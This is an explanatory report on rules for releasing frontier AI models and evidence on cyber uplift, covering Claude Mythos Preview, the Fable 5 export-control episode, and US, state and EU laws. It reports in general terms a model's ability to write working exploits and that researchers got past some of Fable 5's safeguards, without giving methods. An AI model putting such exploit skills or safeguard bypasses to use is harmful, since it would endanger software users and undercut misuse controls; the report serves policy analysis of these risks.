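# Release rules for frontier AI models and the evidence on cyber uplift

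## What release rules and capability uplift are

A release rule is any requirement or agreement that governs whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards a company makes an AI model available. Such rules became urgent for governments in 2026, once the most capable models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Much of the debate about them concerns capability uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it, and how much of that uplift results in harm to real victims.

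### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's tests and risks, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at computer security. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

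In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws and said the model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training gave it a target in the evening and had a working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into an attack, by the next morning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

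People disagreed over whether this would mean more successful attacks. The columnist Thomas Friedman, quoted in Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought that a public release would let every criminal, terrorist group and small country hack major infrastructure. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, founder of the security firm Semgrep. He granted that the model was a real technical advance, but said that nothing known about how such skills "will translate in the field" supported the official reaction. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026),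 the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan regarded Mythos as one of many incremental steps, but still thought that "a few years of constant hacks" might follow while software companies caught up.

### Capability, uplift and marginal risk

Some of this disagreement arises because people use one word for several things. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legal definitions of a frontier model differ, and the models that qualify change over time. By June, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to anyone, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

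A capability is what a model can do in a test, with or without a person directing it. The 181 Firefox exploits are evidence of a capability. Uplift is the change in what a person or group achieves because they have a model, compared with a stated alternative. An uplift figure is therefore meaningful only if the user, task and comparison are specified.

A result from biology has all of these. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts (the user) wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus (the task), some with frontier models and others with the internet alone (the comparison). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would correspond to about 54%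 of the group with models.

How much uplift a model provides can depend heavily on who uses it. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, sorts attackers by their existing abilities. The leading cyber powers have had abilities comparable to Mythos's for some time, though at greater expense, so the model may give them little uplift. Advanced criminal groups would benefit more from lower costs and greater scale than from added skill. Countries and criminals without specialist units and money would gain the most.

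The choice of task matters as much. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing flaws but almost always failed to build exploits, so a study of flaw-finding would have shown little about what users could attack with it.

The comparison causes the most trouble in claims about uplift, because people often leave it out. When Anthropic described its June models, it defined uplift as help toward serious harm that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. The uplift from Mythos Preview looks enormous compared with a search engine but smaller compared with earlier models. Insurance Journal reported that one vulnerability researcher with early access told reporters AI had been finding more bugs than anyone knew what to do with for months, if not years, and that the new model mainly needed less elaborate instructions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized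 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many official definitions of dangerous capability refer to human performance without specifying whether the humans already have AI. It proposes a template sentence in which researchers must fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the alternative used for comparison and the period. It also warns that the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement, although access to a model can leave people no better off, or worse off.

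Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a release. It is the risk that the release adds to existing risk, including that from models and tools already available. Risk here means the probability and severity of harm, the definition from safety standards that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rely on the idea of marginal risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Free programs such as fuzzers, which feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. On this view, the risk from a release should be measured against what an attacker could already do with a fuzzer.

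One finding from Anthropic's tests shows how hard this calculation is. Mythos Preview discovered a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. That is a gain over existing tools, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit, so finding it may add almost no risk.

Evans's "in the field" refers to field-level harm, the damage that real attacks do to real victims, as distinct from results in tests. A threshold is a stated level of compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), capability, uplift or expected harm at which a safeguard or restriction applies. AI companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which require certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity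 Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the precautions reduce it. No such threshold forced the decision in the Mythos case, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, did not require it to withhold the model.

### The chain from a test score to a loss

Five links connect a model to field-level harm:

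1. how well the model performs in tests;
2. how well a person performs with the model;
3. how many attacks people try;
4. what share of those attacks succeed;
5. how much each success costs the victim.

Multiplying the last three gives a yearly loss. The first two matter only through their effect on the others.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, cover the first link. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of these benchmarks, cautions against treating scores as estimates of how likely real incidents are. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, use ordinary risk analysis to explain the gap. A test identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, but that also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them pursue many targets at once, demands little expertise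 or helps them evade defences. The risk also depends on how much harm follows.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the best model on the market solves 10 of 100 exploit-building tasks, and a new one solves 60. The same group of moderately skilled criminals can build working exploits for 20 of 100 flaws with the old model and 40 with the new one. The table gives two possible outcomes over the following year.

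| Link | Old model | New model, gain vanishes | New model, gain grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks solved, of 100 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Exploits built by the criminals, per 100 flaws | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks tried in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Total loss in a year | $10 million | $9.9 million | $120 million |

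In the case where the gain vanishes, total losses fall slightly despite a sixfold gain in the test. The criminals attempt no more attacks than before because they are short of people to negotiate ransoms and move money. Better exploits help them only a little because they already got in mostly with stolen passwords. Meanwhile, their victims have become slightly quicker at restoring systems from backups.

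The increase in real-world losses can exceed the gain measured in a test if a shortage of working exploits had been limiting attacks. Suppose newcomers join in and the number of attacks quadruples, the share that succeed doubles, and criminals move on to bigger companies, which lose 1.5 times as much per incident. Total losses then rise twelvefold (4 × 2 × 1.5), double the sixfold gain in the test.

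Murray and colleagues call these later changes volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a higher chance that attacks succeed) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. The estimates are tentative, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. When they asked nine security experts about one ransomware scenario, the answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than on the probability that each step of an attack would work. Part of this difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed one, but it still suggests that expert judgement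 is least reliable on those quantities.

Phishing does not seem to have surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though language models can write persuasive messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, and that another count fell sharply that spring, apparently because a provider of free web domains had closed. Writing the message may never have been what limited fraudsters, though slow adoption of the models would also explain the figures. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, ranked amateur phishing highest among nine scenarios for uplift from the AI of late 2025. Neither finding is strong evidence against the other, because the crime data cover a period when models were much weaker, and Murray and colleagues got their estimate by prompting a language model to reason like security experts.

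### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Cyber skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. Attackers and defenders look for flaws in much the same way. They read the code, guess where it mishandles an input, and run the program to check. In Anthropic's tests, the end product was a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and an exploit to demonstrate it. A maintainer would want this report to confirm and fix the flaw, but an intruder could also use it unaltered.

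Writing exploits and repairing software draw on the same abilities, so a developer cannot easily train a model in only one of them. Mythos Preview became able to write exploits through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, though Carlini and colleagues did not set out to teach it this skill. The same improvements made the model better at repairing software.

After finding a flaw, a defender has to confirm it, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still unpatched. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, but concede that attackers could have the advantage at first.

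### The forms a release rule can take

Since no rule can separate the good half of the skill from the bad, the stronger rules try to separate users, or requests, or to buy time. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more drastic the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the attackers and bypasses normal lawmaking. Roughly from mildest to strictest, the main forms are these:

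1. Publishing test results. The developer may release what it likes but has to disclose what its tests found. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview even though the public could not buy the model, which it had never done before.
2. Government testing. A public body examines the model, ideally before release. The UK's AI Security Institute tried Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. It found the model ahead of its predecessors but unreliable against well-defended networks, as Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Testing restricts nothing unless some consequence follows from the result.
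3. A waiting period. The developer holds the model back for a fixed time so that others can prepare. Security researchers have a similar custom for individual flaws: Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting one to the software's maintainer and publishing the details.
4. Limited access. Only vetted users, such as security teams, get the model, either before the public or instead of it. Project Glasswing worked this way.
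5. Required safeguards. The public gets the model, but with protections against misuse. Anthropic did this by choice in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for risky requests, including those about cyberattacks, and pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetted users could get the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards under another name, Claude Mythos 5.
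6. A ban. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, its own employees included, from both of those models. The order left Americans' access alone, but Anthropic disabled the models for every customer in order to comply, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* recounts. Customers got them back from 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

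The order is only approximate, because severity depends on who is affected. For an ordinary programmer, Fable 5 with its safeguards was much less restrictive than a preview open only to selected partners. Several of the forms also work only while the developer controls the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a waiting period can delay release, but afterwards nobody can withdraw access or make users keep the safeguards on.

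## The rules in force and the rules proposed

As of December 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the United States without first getting a licence or passing a government test. The companies' arrangements with the federal government are voluntary, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to take two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. California and New York mostly require companies to disclose what they know about their models' risks. The European Commission can request a model's withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses.

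### Testing by agreement

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has agreements with five companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

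CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but NIST mentions no power to delay a release.

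The centre has weakened since then. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Outsiders can therefore no longer check claims about new models against its results. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money.

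### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the May draft, the government would have sought 90 days of access to new models, and an earlier draft would have made the scheme mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

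The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The main decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and codes. After consulting other officials, the director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold measures capability, and the section on frontier models includes no test of how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker or whether anyone has suffered harm.

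The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

In the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe it as a period before public release, but the public might get the model much later, or never, as with Mythos Preview.

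Some observers worried about government involvement in choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. This clause covers only what "this section" authorises, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

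### A framework that the White House did not publish

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. An official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, but the White House would not reveal the contents. Although the order classifies only the benchmark, the official said the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

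On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Various administration officials would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

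The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and states that none of its provisions restrict them after release. The executive order does not distinguish between open-weight models and others. The day after the briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

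Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A coalition of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

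Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since developers could train a model to score just below a known threshold, and the test tasks might help attackers. These reasons apply less clearly to the rules on who reviews a model and who gets early access. Secrecy prevents companies outside the meetings from planning around the rules, and researchers from judging whether the benchmark measures anything related to real attacks.

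### The June export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

The Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals' access reached Anthropic by letter at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence for any such access. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

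The government did not publicly explain the directive. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Commerce spokesperson declined to comment for Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

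Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick then wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as CNA reported. The word "approve" is accurate, although the system officially has no approvals.

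In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, though it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised designated agencies earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about significant weaknesses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

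Anthropic argued that the reported weakness added little marginal risk. It gave the tasks from the Amazon report to weaker models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the weakness gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models.

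The results come from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and its account changed somewhat. Its 12 June statement said only that minor, previously known flaws had been identified, while its later post also mentioned the exploit code. The comparison covers only the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it cannot rule out that officials had a wider concern. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to understand, although CAISI did not issue it.

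The legal basis is also disputed. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a developer "exports" anything when someone abroad prompts a model and gets a reply. Export-control experts told Reuters (in the Miami Herald) that the regulations do not cover remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), if Commerce does have this authority, that authority could extend to many other companies that offer AI over the internet.

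These letters also involve fewer checks than ordinary export licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler confirmed this to lawmakers, S&P Global reported. Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls did not settle any of these legal questions, so developers have to plan for the possibility of another letter.

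### A limited launch by request

The government can delay a release without issuing an order. In June, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after further work with the government.

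OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but refusing probably looked risky because its main competitor lost two products that same month because of a government letter. Google then made a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release, as Forlini reported in August. All this happened before the framework was complete.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta and Nvidia are not among CAISI's five partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

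Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber risks.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An external auditor assesses them.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

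Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). It gives the government no say over when a model is released. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the text allows that the steps might later become law.

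On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A White House task force is also preparing a report on AI risks and the federal government's responsibilities. It had 120 days from about the start of October, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, so the report is due early in 2027.

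### Proposals for a federal law

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Congress has several proposals for such a law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would run a testing programme, and developers would have to provide whatever it needed, possibly including code, training data and the model's parameters. A company that deployed a covered system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done alarmingly well on hacking tests. The department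 would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let the government block a model only after convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

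The two proposals would have changed the June episode in different ways. Under the Senate bill, if Fable 5 had met the compute trigger, Energy Department staff would have had a right to test it, giving the government its own results to compare with Amazon's report. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to present its evidence to a judge. "Imminent" is a hard standard to meet with the evidence available before a release, because tests and trials can show what people could do with a model but rarely show that someone is about to do it.

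Neither proposal had become law by early December, nor had the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress after winning the November midterm elections. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote that month that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

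### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. All covered developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

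The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in one of several specified ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Giving a person expert-level help with biological weapons is enough, so the definition covers biological uplift. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that made human hackers far more productive could therefore fall outside the definition, even if their attacks caused that much harm.

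California cannot use SB 53 to block a release, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large company breaks its own published framework. A company's promise in that framework to withhold a dangerous model therefore has some legal force.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature first passed it, the act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

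### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

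The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives more detail. Its signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. This includes helping human attackers, which California's definition leaves out. Providers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same core duties as providers of closed ones, whereas the US framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

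These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a provider that does not comply. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so it would usually act on a model that Europeans were already using.

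### Who can stop a release

The table compares the main rules and the two proposals whose terms appear above.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements: voluntary | Company provides a model | CAISI's tests, with no pass mark | Company | Voluntary changes |
| Order of 2 June and its framework: voluntary | Cyber capability above a classified level | Classified benchmark | NSA on coverage, company on release | Up to 30 days of early government access |
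| Export-control letter: lifted on 30 June, legal basis disputed | Commerce sees a national security risk | None made public | Commerce Department | Licence requirement, which in June led to a full shutdown |
| White House accord: voluntary | Training or deploying frontier models | Internal checks and external audits | Company and its board | Company fixes the problem |
| SB 53: in force | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Company's own risk assessments | Company on release, attorney general on penalties | Up to $1 million per violation |
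| RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety protocols and incident reports | Company on release, attorney general on penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act: in force | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Provider's tests and the Commission's own evaluation | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: not law | More than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests, with no pass mark | Energy Department on participation | Ban on deployment without participation, at least $1 million a day |
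| Anthropic's draft: not law | Government seeks to block a model | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Block on the model |

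## The case for restricting release before harm is observed

Few current rules allow anyone to stop a launch. Some people want governments to have that power now, before AI-assisted attacks have caused a disaster. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) grants that catastrophic harm from AI is "still theoretical" but argues that the capabilities are real, so every frontier model should have to pass a review before public release. The conservative group Humans First has also called for mandatory testing and government approval, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

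### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it expected similar skills to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic wanted defenders to start first because securing the world's software might take years, while models were likely to improve substantially within months. It gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

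Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete attack.

Anthropic also did not think its safeguards were ready for a public release. It planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model and eventually to offer models of Mythos's class widely. During the limited release, Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who got access. It explained in the system card that its monitoring systems looked for misuse but did not block requests, so that defenders could work freely.

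The decision rested on a forecast from test results, since hardly anyone outside the company had used the model and there was no record of attacks with it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, the policy writer Dean Ball notes that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary urgently convened bank leaders after the announcement, and that large firms joined Glasswing. These responses show that well-informed people were worried, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a public release would have caused.

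### What advocates want governments to do

On 11 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Trump to replace voluntary oversight with a structured review before release. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes this review for developers that have spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI prefers to set thresholds for companies because a model's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date.

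Developers would need a "greenlight" from the review to get federal contracts. That is strong pressure, but a company willing to lose those contracts could apparently still release a model that failed the review. ARI also wants Congress to put the system into law and create a permanent enforcement office.

In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could act if:

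- required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could also restrict models already in use. Evaluators would review a developer's models regularly, but the framework does not require clearance for each launch, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the agency acted. Under Sexton's stricter proposal, a model that failed its review could not go on sale.

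The framework also may not fully cover cyber uplift, because it recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53. If Congress copied that law's wording, a model that greatly helped human hackers might not meet the definition.

A broader reason for caution is that AI may not be a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the car are. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far. But in setting out the case that AI is not normal, he notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

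Thompson wrote a response to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan. According to their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he considers AI abnormal because it can produce dangers that even its developers do not foresee, and he thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services". They complain that he does not specify the restrictions he has in mind. His argument gives regulators a reason to expect unforeseen dangers but does not help them decide which models to hold back.

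### The argument in five premises

The case for early restriction combines these claims:

1. Capability can rise faster than anyone can measure harm. A company may release a better model before there are any statistics on attacks with the last one.
2. Some releases are permanent. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.
3. Attackers can start at once. They do not have to wait for a company or government department to adopt the technology.
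4. Defenders gain from going first. They can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.
5. Evidence of real harm arrives only after there are victims.

On this view, a developer or government should limit access when tests reveal a dangerous capability, and widen it as defences improve. Anthropic argues in its framework that waiting for a perfect policy means having none during a critical period.

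Restricting release can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. To take invented numbers, suppose that a release has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in extra losses, and that a few months of limited access would prevent half of them. Limiting access would then save an expected $500 million (0.05 × $20 billion × 0.5). It would be worthwhile if it cost less than that, even though there is a 95% chance that it would prevent nothing. But if attackers can already get a similar model elsewhere, limiting access would prevent almost none of the losses, and the case for it fails.

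### How well the premises hold

Capability advanced faster than measurement with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company announced the model six weeks later, by which time it had reached the maximum score on one of the standard hacking tests. Crime statistics take much longer than six weeks to appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind.

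A delay in measurement means only that harm could be rising unnoticed. Phishing reports did not surge in the year after ChatGPT's release, despite similar fears. The delay is also shorter for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can check its records for misuse. Nobody has such records for copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

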